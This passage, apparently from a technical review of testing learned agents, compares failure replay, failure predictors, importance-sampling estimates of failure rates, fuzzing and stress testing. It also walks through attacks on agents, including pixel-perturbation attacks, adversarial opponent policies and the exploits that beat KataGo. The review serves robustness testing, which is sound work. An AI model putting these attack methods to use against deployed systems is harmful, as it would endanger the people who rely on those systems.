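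To allow for this, Xu and colleagues grouped novel failures by the agent's behaviour and counted how many groups each method reached. The count depends on how many groups there are, so they repeated it for every number from 2 to 40. With ranking, DreamTest covered the most groups on parking and the humanoid at almost every number of groups. On DonkeyCar, several other methods covered more when the groups were few and broad, and DreamTest covered the most when they were finer. Behaviour groups only approximate separate causes, because two cars may leave the road in the same way for different reasons, and one weakness may produce several kinds of crash.

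Biagiola and Tonella's counts do not separate new failures from repeats, so the 27 parking failures and 42 DonkeyCar failures they found with the genetic algorithm may include some that replay would have found. Their experiment with random starting points avoids this problem, because a search from a random configuration is very unlikely to arrive at a recorded one.

### What the extra failures cost

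Xu and colleagues compare methods by failures per simulator run, which is the right measure if runs are slow. DreamTest's advantage is smaller at first when measured in time. Training one DreamTest model takes about 20 minutes for parking or the humanoid and about an hour for DonkeyCar, while INDAGO's network takes less than ten minutes. Training ten DonkeyCar models one after another takes about ten hours, not counting tuning.

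Testing 50 DonkeyCar tracks chosen by ranking takes 25 to 30 minutes, or a little over 30 seconds per track. Training ten models and using them once takes ten and a half hours, enough time for random testing to run over 1,000 tracks. At no more than 0.7 failures per 50 tracks, random testing would find up to about 15 failures, compared with 12.2 for DreamTest. With a single model, DreamTest finds 7.7 failures in about an hour and a half, while random testing would find at most two or three. Once the models exist, each further set of 50 runs takes only half an hour, so the ten-model version soon finds more failures than random testing too.

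Hill climbing on DonkeyCar is much slower. It took 30 to 40 hours for 50 proposals, whichever predictor guided it, because many recorded failures are close to the limits of the track rules and the search kept producing invalid tracks. Biagiola and Tonella had reached almost the opposite conclusion about the same environment. They argued that its complicated track rules make it more efficient to alter an existing valid track than to generate new ones. But they stopped each search after 30 seconds, and a search that finds no valid alteration by then returns the original track.

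## Can these tests measure how often the agent fails?

Agents fail far more often on cases that a tester has selected than on ordinary ones. For example, Uesato and colleagues' middle humanoid fell once in 33 episodes when their predictor chose the poses and once in 110,000 on random poses. The failure rate on selected cases mostly measures how well the tester picked them. To estimate the rate on ordinary cases from it, the tester has to know how often the environment's generator would have produced each selected case.

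### What a passed replay shows

The generator's configurations divide into those on the replay list and all the others, so the agent's failure rate is

p = (share on the list) × (failure rate on the list) + (share off the list) × (failure rate off the list).

A replay without failures shows only that the failure rate on the list is low. Uesato and colleagues drew their humanoid's starting poses from a collection of 60 million. A list of 10,000 recorded falls covers less than 0.02% of that collection, and passing all of them does not limit the failure rate on the rest. Repeating the replays therefore gives no upper bound on p. N random episodes without a failure do give an upper bound of 3/N, because the generator produces them with the same frequencies that define p.

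All five Driving agents passed their replay lists but still crashed on random tracks. In *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022) trained an agent to brake a car for an obstacle. They write that a well-trained agent generally passes all its replayed failures, but their own agent still failed about once in 22,000 random episodes in the harder of two scenarios. Like passing a regression test in ordinary software, passing every replay confirms that known faults have not come back.

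If the generator also supplied the training configurations, a tester can use the log to estimate how often the agent fails. About 2.6% of the parking agent's logged episodes ended in failure, and the finished agent fails on 40% of those configurations and 0.45% of the rest. Weighting each rate by its share of the log gives 2.6% × 40% + 97.4% × 0.45%, or about 1.5%, close to the 1.4% that Xu and colleagues measured. Replaying only the logged failures gives the first term, 1.0%, which is a lower estimate because it omits failures on the other configurations.

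The second term takes the most reruns to estimate precisely. A tester who reran all 118 recorded failures but only 200 of the recorded passes would expect 0.9 failures among those passes. The estimated failure rate would be 1.0% if none of them failed, 1.5% if one did and 2.0% if two did. The estimate also applies only to configurations the agent has trained on, which may be easier for it than new ones.

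### Counting each failure at its proper weight

Importance sampling applies the same correction to individual configurations. The tester draws configurations from a distribution of their own choosing, the proposal q, which produces dangerous ones more often than the generator does. Each failure then counts for less if the proposal made its configuration more common, and for more if the proposal made it rarer. If p_X(x) is the generator's probability of producing configuration x, the weight is

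W = p_X(x) / q(x),

and the estimate from n episodes is

P̂ = (1/n) × (W_1 C_1 + W_2 C_2 + … + W_n C_n),

where C is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass.

For example, suppose hairpin tracks make up 1% of the generator's tracks and a tester uses them for half of 1,000 drives. A crash on a hairpin has weight 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and a crash on any other track has weight 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, which is 99 times as much. If the agent crashes ten times on hairpins and once elsewhere, the raw crash rate is 1.1%, but the weighted estimate is (10 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.98)/1,000, or about 0.2%.

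The estimate is right on average if the proposal can produce every configuration in which the agent can fail. The average of W × C over the proposal is the sum over all x of q(x) × [p_X(x)/q(x)] × f*(x), where f*(x) is the true failure probability. The q(x) cancels, leaving the sum of p_X(x) f*(x), which is p. A bad predictor therefore doesn't bias the estimate, but it can make single estimates very unreliable.

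### Why the square root

The best proposal is the one whose estimates vary least from test to test. Because C is 0 or 1, C² equals C, so the variance per episode is

(sum over x of p_X(x)² f*(x) / q(x)) − p².

Only the sum depends on q. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it can't be smaller than Z², where Z is the average of √f*(x) over the generator's configurations. It reaches that minimum when

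q(x) = p_X(x) √f*(x) / Z.

The tester should therefore sample each configuration in proportion to its frequency times the square root of its failure probability. Uesato and colleagues prove this. Because the true failure probability f* is unknown, they use their predictor's estimate f instead.

Suppose a car crashes on 1% of its drives on narrow tracks, which make up 1% of all tracks, and never crashes elsewhere, so p = 0.0001. The outcome of a random drive has a variance of about 0.0001. With a perfect predictor, every test drive is on a narrow track and each crash has weight 0.01, so the variance is 0.01² × 0.01 − 0.0001², or just under 0.000001, which is about 100 times smaller. An estimate with a 10% standard error takes about a million random drives or 9,900 selected ones.

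The gain depends on how concentrated the failures are. For small p, the largest possible gain is about p/Z². If the car had the same chance of crashing on every track, p/Z² would equal 1 and even a perfect predictor would not help.

The square root matters when some configurations fail much more reliably than others. Suppose the car also always crashes in tunnels, which appear on 0.01% of tracks. Narrow tracks and tunnels then each contribute 0.0001 to the failure rate of 0.0002. Sampling in proportion to f* itself would split the drives evenly between them, which wastes drives on tunnels, where every drive has the same result. With the square root, 91% of the drives are on narrow tracks and 9% are in tunnels. The even split would need about 70% more drives for the same precision.

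### Drawing the sample

The tester still has to draw configurations from q. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses a grid of 500 by 500 points for systems with two inputs, but a grid is hopeless for a humanoid with 47. Uesato and colleagues use rejection sampling instead:

1. Draw a configuration x from the generator.
2. Keep it with probability f(x)^α, where α is normally 1/2. Otherwise, discard it and draw another.
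3. Run the agent from the configuration that was kept, and add C/f(x)^α to a running total S.
4. Repeat until the budget of T episodes runs out.
5. Score a much larger number of new random configurations, without running the agent, and average f^α over them to get Z.
6. Report Z × S/T.

The tester doesn't need to know p_X(x), the probability of a particular track or pose, because it cancels from the weight and leaves Z/f(x)^α. This is convenient when the generator is a program that builds random tracks and throws away the ones that cross themselves. In the narrow-track case, the procedure discards 999 of every 1,000 tracks, but drawing and scoring a track takes much less computation than driving it.

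Multiplying every score by the same constant doesn't affect the estimate, because the changes to Z and the weights cancel. The scores can therefore be too high or too low overall, but their ratios must be roughly right over the whole range. This is a stricter requirement than in failure search, where only the top of the ranking matters. The scores from Xu and colleagues' DreamTest are not probabilities, because failures were more common in the model's training data than in the log. A tester could still use them here, but would need extra episodes if the ratios were distorted.

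Adjusting the exponent α gives some protection against a bad predictor. Setting α to 0 gives random testing, and raising it concentrates testing on cases with high predicted failure probabilities. Uesato and colleagues suggest a larger α if the predictor tends to overestimate these probabilities and a smaller one if it tends to underestimate them.

Failure searches can't supply these weights in practice. Nobody knows the probability that a genetic algorithm will arrive at a particular track. For a search that picks the highest score from a random pool, the probability can be calculated but is useless, because a pose with a median score would have a 1 in 2^9,999 chance of ranking first in a pool of 10,000.

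### How many episodes it saved

Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes each method needs to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability. They ran each method many times and counted how often its estimate was off by more than that. They took the true failure rate from separate random tests of 5 million episodes on Driving and 20 million on the humanoid.

| | Random testing | Predictor and reweighting | Ratio |
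|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 11,000 episodes | 750 episodes | about 14 |
| Humanoid | 510,000 episodes | 15,000 episodes | 34 |

At about 2.5 seconds per humanoid episode, the predictor-guided estimate cuts the test from 15 days to ten and a half hours. The test then needs about 5% as many episodes as training used, down from nearly twice as many. The predictor-guided estimate also did better with factors stricter and looser than three.

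The same predictor made failure search 3,100 times faster on the humanoid, compared with a 34-fold gain for estimation. The gain is smaller because a search can consider only the most dangerous poses, whereas an estimate must also include falls from moderately dangerous poses, in proportion to how common they are.

### When the predictor misses some of the failures

In the example with narrow tracks and tunnels, the predictor could easily know nothing about tunnels, because a log of 10,000 episodes would contain only about one tunnel. It would then correctly give narrow tracks a score of 1% and every other track, including tunnels, 1 in 100 million. The table shows what would happen in a test of 10,000 drives.

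| | Narrow tracks | Tunnels | Other tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the generator's tracks | 1% | 0.01% | 98.99% |
| Chance of a crash | 1% | 100% | 0 |
| Share of test drives | 91% | 0.0009% | 9% |
| Weight of one crash | 0.011 | 11 | – |
| Expected crashes in the test | 91 | 0.09 | 0 |

In 91% of tests, the car never enters a tunnel. The estimate is then about 0.0001, half the true rate, and the standard error calculated from the 91 crashes on narrow tracks is only about 10%. In most of the other tests, the car crashes in one tunnel, which adds 11/10,000 and raises the estimate to about 0.0012, six times the true rate. The average over all tests is exactly right, but almost no single test is close to it. The true variance is more than five times that of random testing, though the results of a typical test don't show this.

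Arief, Bai and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021). In their example, a number drawn from the standard normal distribution counts as a failure if it is above γ or below −kγ. The tester knows only about the upper region and samples from a normal distribution centred on γ. Unless the sample is enormous, the estimate will be close to the probability of the upper region alone, with a small apparent error. With γ = 4 and k = 0.75, the true failure rate is about 0.0014 and the test's estimate is about 0.00003, 44 times too low.

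Uesato and colleagues take their results as evidence that their predictor covers all the failures, since badly undersampling some of them would make the variance of the estimate very large. That inference works when the true rate is known, as it was after 20 million random episodes. A tester who needs the method because they can't run that many episodes would see only the small apparent error. Even when the true rate is known, a predictor could miss configurations that account for more than half of all failures and still give estimates above p/3, within the allowed factor of three.

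They offer two other reasons for confidence. First, a predictor that learned from weaker agents will usually overestimate failure probabilities, which leaves fewer configurations with scores near zero. Second, for the humanoid, the nearest-neighbour memory gives a high score to any pose unlike those in the log. The ordinary network they used for Driving has no such safeguard. With a similar memory, the tests would often include tunnels, provided the network recognised them as unfamiliar.

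Blind spots occur in practice. Xu and colleagues tested INDAGO's pass-or-fail network on parking spots that had never been targets in the log, and its AUROC was 0.43, worse than random guessing. The network tended to score the agent's failures lower than its passes, so a tester who sampled by those scores could easily do worse than random testing. DreamTest's AUROC on the same spots was 0.63, down from 0.82 on familiar configurations. Vardhan and Sztipanovits found that the quality of the failure predictor varied widely between training runs, which they attribute to agents that don't improve steadily.

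Arief and colleagues address this by estimating an upper bound on the failure rate instead of the rate itself. They train a classifier that is allowed to label safe cases as failures but not failures as safe, then estimate the probability of everything it labels a failure. If the classifier is poor, the bound is higher than necessary but still valid. This guarantee assumes that any case more extreme than a failing one also fails. That is reasonable for the speed of a car approaching an obstacle, but a parking layout or a set of 47 joint positions and velocities has no obvious "more extreme" direction.

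### Keeping some of the test random

As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues propose running random testing and the predictor-guided test side by side. The tester uses the estimate from random testing if it finds several failures, and the predictor-guided estimate otherwise. Running both tests takes at most twice as many episodes as random testing alone.

The rule limits the amount of testing better than it limits the error. In the tunnel example, 10,000 random drives would produce two crashes on average, one on a narrow track and one in a tunnel. That is probably too few to count as "several", so the tester would usually report the guided estimate, which is half the true rate. Two crashes would also not look suspicious when the guided estimate predicts one. Exposing the problem would take something like 100,000 random drives, with about 20 crashes instead of the predicted ten. A larger blind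 spot would show up after far fewer drives.

Another option is defensive mixing, which changes the proposal so that a fixed share λ of the test episodes comes straight from the generator. This keeps every weight below 1/λ, and the variance can't be more than about 1/λ times that of random testing. Two papers use mixtures that bound the weights. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimates the error rates of language models, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) seeks a high-confidence bound on failures from a given set of starting states.

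Even with bounded weights, a test can miss the failures in its blind spot. With λ = 10%, the test in the tunnel example would still miss every tunnel more than 80% of the time. In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) restrict their proposal distribution so that the variance is always finite, but they warn that this alone does not make an estimate stable for a fixed number of samples.

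If no weight exceeds w, a clean test gives an upper bound on p, because p is at most w times the agent's failure rate under the proposal. After n clean episodes, the tester can conclude that this rate is below about 3/n, so p is below about 3w/n. For defensive mixing, w is 1/λ and the bound is 3/(λn), the same bound the λn random episodes would give alone. Without assumptions about the predictor, clean guided episodes therefore don't tighten the upper bound. Failure replay is the extreme case with no random episodes, so neither w nor the bound has a limit.

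He, Tian and colleagues applied these methods to learned robot controllers in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026). They train a predictor on runs of the controller to score the risk of each candidate situation, and they mix in a small share of uniform sampling. For a simulated four-legged robot on difficult terrain, they estimated a failure rate of 0.000358 from 119,990 weighted episodes. The same number of random episodes would have produced about 43 failures, enough for a relative standard error of about 15%, so random testing was still feasible at this failure rate.

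The method was much less attractive for a physical robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate. With 50 trials, He and colleagues estimated a failure rate of 11%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 17%. The weights were so uneven that the effective sample size was only about 12 equally weighted trials. However, that measure ignores which trials failed, and the interval was still narrower than the roughly 2% to 20% that 50 random trials would give at the same failure rate.

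He and colleagues caution that their interval does not include uncertainty about the predictor. They also use the same predictor to choose training situations, to decide which of two controllers acts, and to sample the test situations. If the predictor wrongly rates a situation as safe, the robot practices it less and the test is less likely to include it.

### Choosing between checkpoints

Comparing checkpoints also requires failure rates. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 humanoid checkpoints, and at each stage selected the one with the lowest estimated failure rate. Random testing left 36 of them tied with no falls, and even 500,000 episodes, more than training had used, did not identify the best ones. The predictor-guided test soon made the weak checkpoints fall, and so found a checkpoint more than three times as reliable.

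One predictor covers all 50 checkpoints because its input includes the training step. The threefold gain is probably an underestimate, because the researchers assigned a failure rate of 1 in 160,000, instead of zero, to the two checkpoints that never fell in their longest random test.

A tester shouldn't report the lowest estimate as the agent's failure rate, because picking the lowest of many noisy estimates favours those that came out low by luck. If all 50 checkpoints were equally reliable and each estimate had a standard error of 30% of the true rate, the lowest would typically be about a third of that rate. A new test of the selected checkpoint avoids this bias.

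But a new test with the same predictor would not reveal a shared blind spot, and choosing a checkpoint by its test results can make the effect of a blind spot worse. Suppose one checkpoint crashes on 1% of drives on narrow tracks and handles tunnels perfectly, while another crashes on 0.5% of drives on narrow tracks and in every tunnel. Their true failure rates are 0.0001 and 0.00015. A test that overlooks tunnels would usually give estimates of 0.0001 and 0.00005, so the tester would release the second checkpoint even though it crashes more often.

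### Failures that depend on luck during the episode

In all of these estimates, the tester controls only the starting configuration. If a car crashes mainly because of a gust of wind halfway round the track, no choice of track will make crashes much more common, and the gain p/Z² will be close to 1.

In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer extend importance sampling to random disturbances at every step. A network takes the current state and outputs a proposal distribution, from which a disturbance is sampled, such as a push on a pendulum that a controller is balancing. The weight of an episode is the product, over all steps, of the disturbance's natural probability divided by its probability under the proposal. In their pendulum example, 200 ordinary runs contained no failures,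 while sampling from the trained proposal produced falls in both directions. On four systems, they report more accurate estimates than those from random testing and other importance sampling methods.

The product of many ratios can easily become tiny or huge. If each step's ratio is 0.95, the weight after 300 steps is about 2 in 10 million, and if each is 1.05, it is about 2 million. Delecki and colleagues also start without a training log, so their method needs a continuous measure of how close each episode came to failure, such as the pendulum's angle. A pass-or-fail record, as in the humanoid experiments, would give it almost nothing to learn from at first.

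In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), Yang, Mittal and colleagues study agents whose failures come from the randomness of their own actions. The agents are language models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. To estimate how often a rare event happens, they sample from a copy of the model whose weights have been altered to make the event more likely. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, and checked its estimates against independent ones.

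## How do these tests compare with other adversarial methods?

In failure replay, failure predictors and seeded search, the tester picks the configuration and then lets the episode run undisturbed. Other methods interfere during the episode by changing what the agent observes, putting a hostile second agent in the environment, or controlling random events such as gusts of wind. A few others also pick the starting situation but work without a training log. The 50-run comparison by Xu and colleagues included only fuzzing from these other methods, so the rest can be compared only by what they need and which failures they can reach.

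### Small changes to what the agent observes

An observation attack leaves the car on its ordinary track and alters the camera image before it reaches the network. The road and the car's position on it stay the same. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, brought this kind of attack from image recognition to reinforcement learning. At every step of the episode, the attacker:

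1. takes the image on which the agent is about to act;
2. calculates, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would make the agent's preferred action less likely;
3. moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the harmful direction;
4. passes the altered image to the agent.

If J is a loss that grows as the preferred action becomes less likely, the change to the image is

η = ε × sign(∇ₓJ).

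The gradient ∇ₓJ comes from the agent's own network, so the attacker needs its weights.

Huang and colleagues attacked agents trained with three different algorithms on four Atari games, and averaged the score over ten episodes. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a change of ε = 0.001 often cut the score by half or more. An ordinary 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels, about 0.004 apart, so a change of 0.001 disappears when the image is rounded. This attack therefore could not crash a car that uses an 8-bit camera, but it does show that the network is very sensitive to differences too small to matter.

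A variant of the attack concentrates the same total change in a few pixels. An input of four 84-by-84 images has 28,224 values, so ε = 0.001 allows a total change of about 28, enough to turn 28 black pixels white. In Pong, the best way to use this total was to draw a fake ball below the real one. This variant did the most damage for a given ε, and a camera could record its changes.

An attacker without the weights can train a separate agent on the same task, calculate the changes for that agent, and use them on the target. Huang and colleagues found that this works less well, especially if the two agents learned with different algorithms, but it still lowered scores significantly in most games.

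Later attacks aim to lower the victim's total reward over time instead of spoiling each action separately. SA-RL trains a second agent to alter the victim's observations and rewards it for lowering the victim's reward. PA-AD trains an agent to choose the direction in which to push the victim's behaviour, then calculates the change to the observation that pushes it that way. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) tests both, along with weaker attacks, on four simulated walking robots. The table gives average total reward. The last two columns are for agents trained to withstand such attacks.

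| Robot | No attack | Random noise | SA-RL | PA-AD | Robust agent, no attack | Robust agent, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,923 | 79 | 823 | 2,101 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 4,628 | 719 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 4,463 | −213 | −69 | 1,412 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 5,329 | −1,398 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 |

Random noise within the same limits reduced the ordinary agents' reward by 1% to 12%, while the best attack reduced it by at least 93%. Few of the possible changes are harmful, so random noise almost never produces one, just as random poses almost never made Uesato and colleagues' humanoid fall. SA-RL did more damage than PA-AD on Hopper and HalfCheetah but less on the other two, so a tester who tries only one attack can badly overestimate an agent's robustness.

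A low reward doesn't show what went wrong. *RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that collects coins. An attack meant to lower its reward only has to keep it away from the coins, but the tester may want to know whether an attacker could steer it into a bomb. The method first trains a separate agent to show the unwanted behaviour, and it learns what counts as unwanted from comparisons between pairs of short clips. In the experiments, a program with access to the true goal made these comparisons, up to 9,000 per task. The method then trains an attacker to change the victim's observations so that the victim acts like the separate agent.

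The victims were simulated robot arms, each with one skill, such as unlocking a door. In one set of tests, an attack succeeded if the arm moved the object to within five centimetres of a place the attacker had chosen. On the door-unlocking task, RAT succeeded in 97% of episodes, the next-best attack in 11%, and random noise in none. But on the window-closing task, SA-RL with the true goal as its reward succeeded 99% of the time, against 72.5% for RAT.

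Observation attacks start from ordinary configurations, so they find failures where the agent normally passes and failure replay would find nothing. They don't help find dangerous configurations. The Ant's average reward collapses under attack, which suggests that the attack works from most starting positions, not just the hard ones. Observation attacks also can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because nobody knows how often a camera would produce the exact error an attack uses.

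These attacks become more useful if the tester ties the size of the change to real equipment. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, describe two kinds of attack. One looks for the worst change within a fixed limit, as in the experiments above, and the other looks for the smallest change that alters the agent's decision. A tester can compare that smallest change with the known error of the sensor. If the sensor's error can be larger, the failure could happen in practice, though perhaps very rarely.

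### An opponent trained to make the agent fail

In *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), the attacker is a second agent in the same environment and can affect the victim's observations only through its own behaviour. It can observe the victim and play against it any number of times, but it has no access to the victim's weights. Because the victim no longer learns, it is effectively part of the environment, so the attacker can train with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and a reward for winning.

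The victims were simulated robots that had learned competitive games by playing against earlier versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games. An adversarial blocker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training, won 86%. It never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over untouched.

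Gleave and colleagues tested two explanations for the runner's losses to the hostile blocker. The first was that the runner had never met an opponent like it. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the losses, because blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games. The second explanation was that the blocker's body confuses the runner's network. To test this, they replaced the runner's information about its opponent with a fixed, typical position. This "blind" runner beat the hostile blocker 99% of the time, although it lost 78% of games to the ordinary one.

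The attack worked less well in some settings. In a sumo game where the attacker loses if it falls, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against the other two the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did. The attack also did much worse when both players were four-legged "ants", which have fewer joints to pose in confusing ways.

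Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner further against the hostile blocker, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But a new blocker trained against the repaired runner won at least as often as the first had, by lying flat and tripping the runner instead of confusing it. The same thing happened with a runner that had practised against both hostile and ordinary opponents. A tester who only replayed the old attack would have missed this and concluded that training had nearly fixed the problem.

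Failure replay would have missed both attacks, because a configuration in this game describes only how the two bodies start, and the danger comes from what the blocker does afterwards. If the tester restores a starting position from the log and lets an ordinary blocker play, the result is an ordinary game. The victim's log also contains no games against an opponent that lies down on purpose.

Testing with the log takes far fewer episodes than training an adversarial policy. That policy trained for 20 million steps, which is about 67,000 episodes at 300 steps each, the length Xu and colleagues used for their humanoid. Uesato and colleagues' predictor found a fall in 33 episodes. The comparison is unfair to the adversarial policy, though, because it had to learn a skill from scratch and found a weakness that no choice of starting pose would expose.

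Later versions attack more efficiently. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, used the language model GPT-4o to write the attacker's reward. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o generated four reward formulas, the researchers briefly trained an attacker with each, and GPT-4o selected the best as the basis for the next round. For the sumo game, the final formula rewards the attacker at first for staying upright and later for unbalancing its opponent.

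They also found the moments when the victim is most vulnerable, by replacing its action with a random one and measuring how much worse it did. In a sumo game, random actions at randomly chosen moments raised the victim's failure rate from 65% to 68%, while the same number of random actions at the most vulnerable moments raised it to 88%. Further training focused on these moments improved every attacker.

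The complete method won 85% of You Shall Not Pass games, compared with 51% for an attacker with a plain win-or-lose reward. When a car had to merge onto a highway, it caused failures in 60% of episodes, compared with 33%. These comparisons are only between attackers. In a separate experiment on the same six tasks, victims with unaltered actions failed in 39% to 65% of episodes, so a good part of the attackers' success may be failures that would have happened anyway.

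An adversarial policy gives a lower bound on how often the strongest possible opponent could beat the agent. If one opponent wins 86% of games, the strongest wins at least 86%. A failed attack doesn't give an upper bound, because the attacker may not have trained for long enough.

### KataGo and its earlier versions

The best-known attack of this kind beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), the attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. It used these queries to predict KataGo's replies while planning its own moves.

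They found two weaknesses. The first attacker tricks KataGo into passing too early. KataGo treats a corner as its own territory, but under the computer rules it was using, a few of the attacker's stones left there cancel the points. When KataGo passes, the attacker passes too, and the game ends with the attacker ahead. This attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead). It trained for 20.4 days of graphics-processor time, 0.13% of what KataGo had used.

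Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing too early, and trained a second attacker. This one lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Ordinary amateurs easily beat both attackers, so the attackers were exploiting specific weaknesses in KataGo rather than playing better Go.

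The attacker was trained partly against weaker past versions of KataGo. An untrained attacker loses nearly every game against the finished program, so it wins too rarely to learn. Testers of very reliable agents face the same difficulty. KataGo's developers have published checkpoints from its entire training, and the attacker that exploits early passing started against one from about a quarter of the way through. Whenever its win rate passed a set threshold, it moved on to a stronger opponent, until it was playing the final version. In other attacks, the researchers also made the opponent stronger by giving it more search.

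Uesato and colleagues' continuation approach follows the same logic of learning from a version of the agent that fails often and applying what was learned to one that rarely fails. But Wang and colleagues used the old agent differently.

- Failure replay reuses situations in which the old agent failed. Wang and colleagues reused the old agent itself, as an easier opponent.
- A replay list includes failures that later training has fixed. The Go attacker has to keep winning as its opponents improve, so a trick that stops working costs it games, and it has to change the trick or find another.
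- Replay needs the log and the final agent. The Go attack needs the old checkpoints in a form that can still play, but no log.

Replaying failures from KataGo's training log would be of little use. KataGo learns by playing against itself, so nearly every game ends in a loss for one copy and would count as a failure. A normal game also starts from an empty board, so the starting configuration contains almost no information about what went wrong. Recorded failures are most useful when the starting situation itself is dangerous, such as a sharp bend.

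Both approaches depend on the old agent sharing weaknesses with the new one. If a weakness appears only late in training, a replay list of earlier failures will miss it. The Go attacker finishes its training against the final version, so it could still find a late weakness, but training gives it little incentive to do so if it already has a trick that works.

### Where the next attack starts from

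After the attack became known, KataGo's developers began to include positions with such rings in its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the updated program never lost to the original attacker. When they trained that attacker further against the updated program, its win rate rose to 92% with a slight variant of its old strategy. This further training used 8% as much computing as the defence had.

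They also tried starting from an early checkpoint of the attacker, one that had only just learned to beat KataGo at its weakest, to encourage it to explore. It found a different weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then could not take the stone it expected in return because of a rule against repeating a position. This attacker won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. Starting from an early checkpoint does not always find a new weakness, though. Against another version of KataGo, which had gone through nine rounds of attack and retraining, an attacker with the same starting point ended up attacking rings again and won 81% of games.

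A tester who seeds a search from recorded failures faces a similar choice. Starting from the most successful known failure finds another one fastest, but the new failure will probably be similar. Starting from an earlier or less successful point takes longer but is more likely to find a different failure. Xu and colleagues' genetic algorithm, which mostly returned copies of recorded DonkeyCar failures, is an extreme case of staying close to known failures.

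### Search without a training log

Testers often have no training log. They may have bought the agent from another company, or its developers may have kept only the final network. They can still search for failing configurations, but they have to run the agent to learn where to look.

Fuzzing is a standard way to test ordinary software by changing inputs at random and keeping the promising ones. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) adapted it to agents. The tool keeps a collection of configurations, changes one, runs the agent on the result and records any failure. According to Betten and colleagues, it uses two measures to choose which configurations to change next. Sensitivity is how much the agent's total reward differed between a configuration and its altered copy. Freshness is how different the new episode was from all previous ones, according to a statistical model that the tool keeps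 updating.

Pang and colleagues compared the tool with and without the statistical model in twelve-hour campaigns on four tasks, and concluded that the model helped. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) repeated the work and reached the opposite conclusion, since the simpler version without the model found more failures in most cases. These failure counts don't show whether the model leads to more varied failures.

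Fuzzing has the most trouble with very reliable agents, because it learns from the agent's own episodes and few of those are failures. A tester can run about 17,000 episodes of Uesato and colleagues' humanoid in twelve hours, at 2.5 seconds per episode. Random testing would find a fall by the middle agent in about one such campaign in seven. A fuzzer would have to be more than six times as efficient as random testing to expect one fall, and before its first failure it has only differences in reward to guide it. The predictor trained on the log took less than an hour and a half to find a fall, including its training time.

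Reference-trace testing (Tappler and colleagues, 2022), which hands control to the agent at boundary states, avoids this problem because it does not search for the agent's failures. A search program solves the task without the agent, so the search takes the same amount of computation whether the agent fails once in ten episodes or once in a million, and a tester can reuse the boundary states for every later agent. The tester can also hand over control a few steps earlier to measure how much time an agent needs to react.

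The search backtracks, so the simulator must be able to return to an earlier state. The task also has to be simple enough for a search program to solve, and search is much easier in a game with a few buttons than for a humanoid with dozens of joints. The tests cover only situations near the solution that the program happened to find.

Adaptive stress testing looks for failures caused by bad luck during an episode. The tester starts with a model of the random events, such as how often a gust of wind hits the car and how strong it is. A search algorithm, often itself a reinforcement learning agent, then chooses the events at each step. Its aim is to make the agent fail through the least unlikely sequence of events, so it gets a bonus for a failure and, at every step, a penalty that grows with the improbability of the event it chose. Among all sequences x₁, x₂, … that end in failure, it looks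 for the one with the highest value of

log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + …,

where p is the probability of each event under the model.

The result shows a developer the most plausible way for the agent to fail, but its probability is a poor estimate of how often failures happen. Suppose a gust hits the car at 1% of steps, and the car leaves the road if three gusts come in a row. The most likely failing sequence is three gusts in the first three steps, with a probability of one in a million. In an episode of 300 steps, the three gusts can start at any of 298 steps, so the car actually crashes in about three of every 10,000 episodes. The probability of the single sequence is therefore only a lower bound on the crash rate, and is about 300 times too low. Delecki and colleagues' importance sampling, which also controls disturbances at every step, is the right choice for estimating the rate.

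Stress testing and failure replay find different failures. A car that crashes only in a gust may pass every recorded track if the wind is calm during replay. Stress testing could find that crash on any track, but like fuzzing it starts with no information about where the failures are, so it needs some measure of how close an episode came to failure.

### Tests meant for every agent

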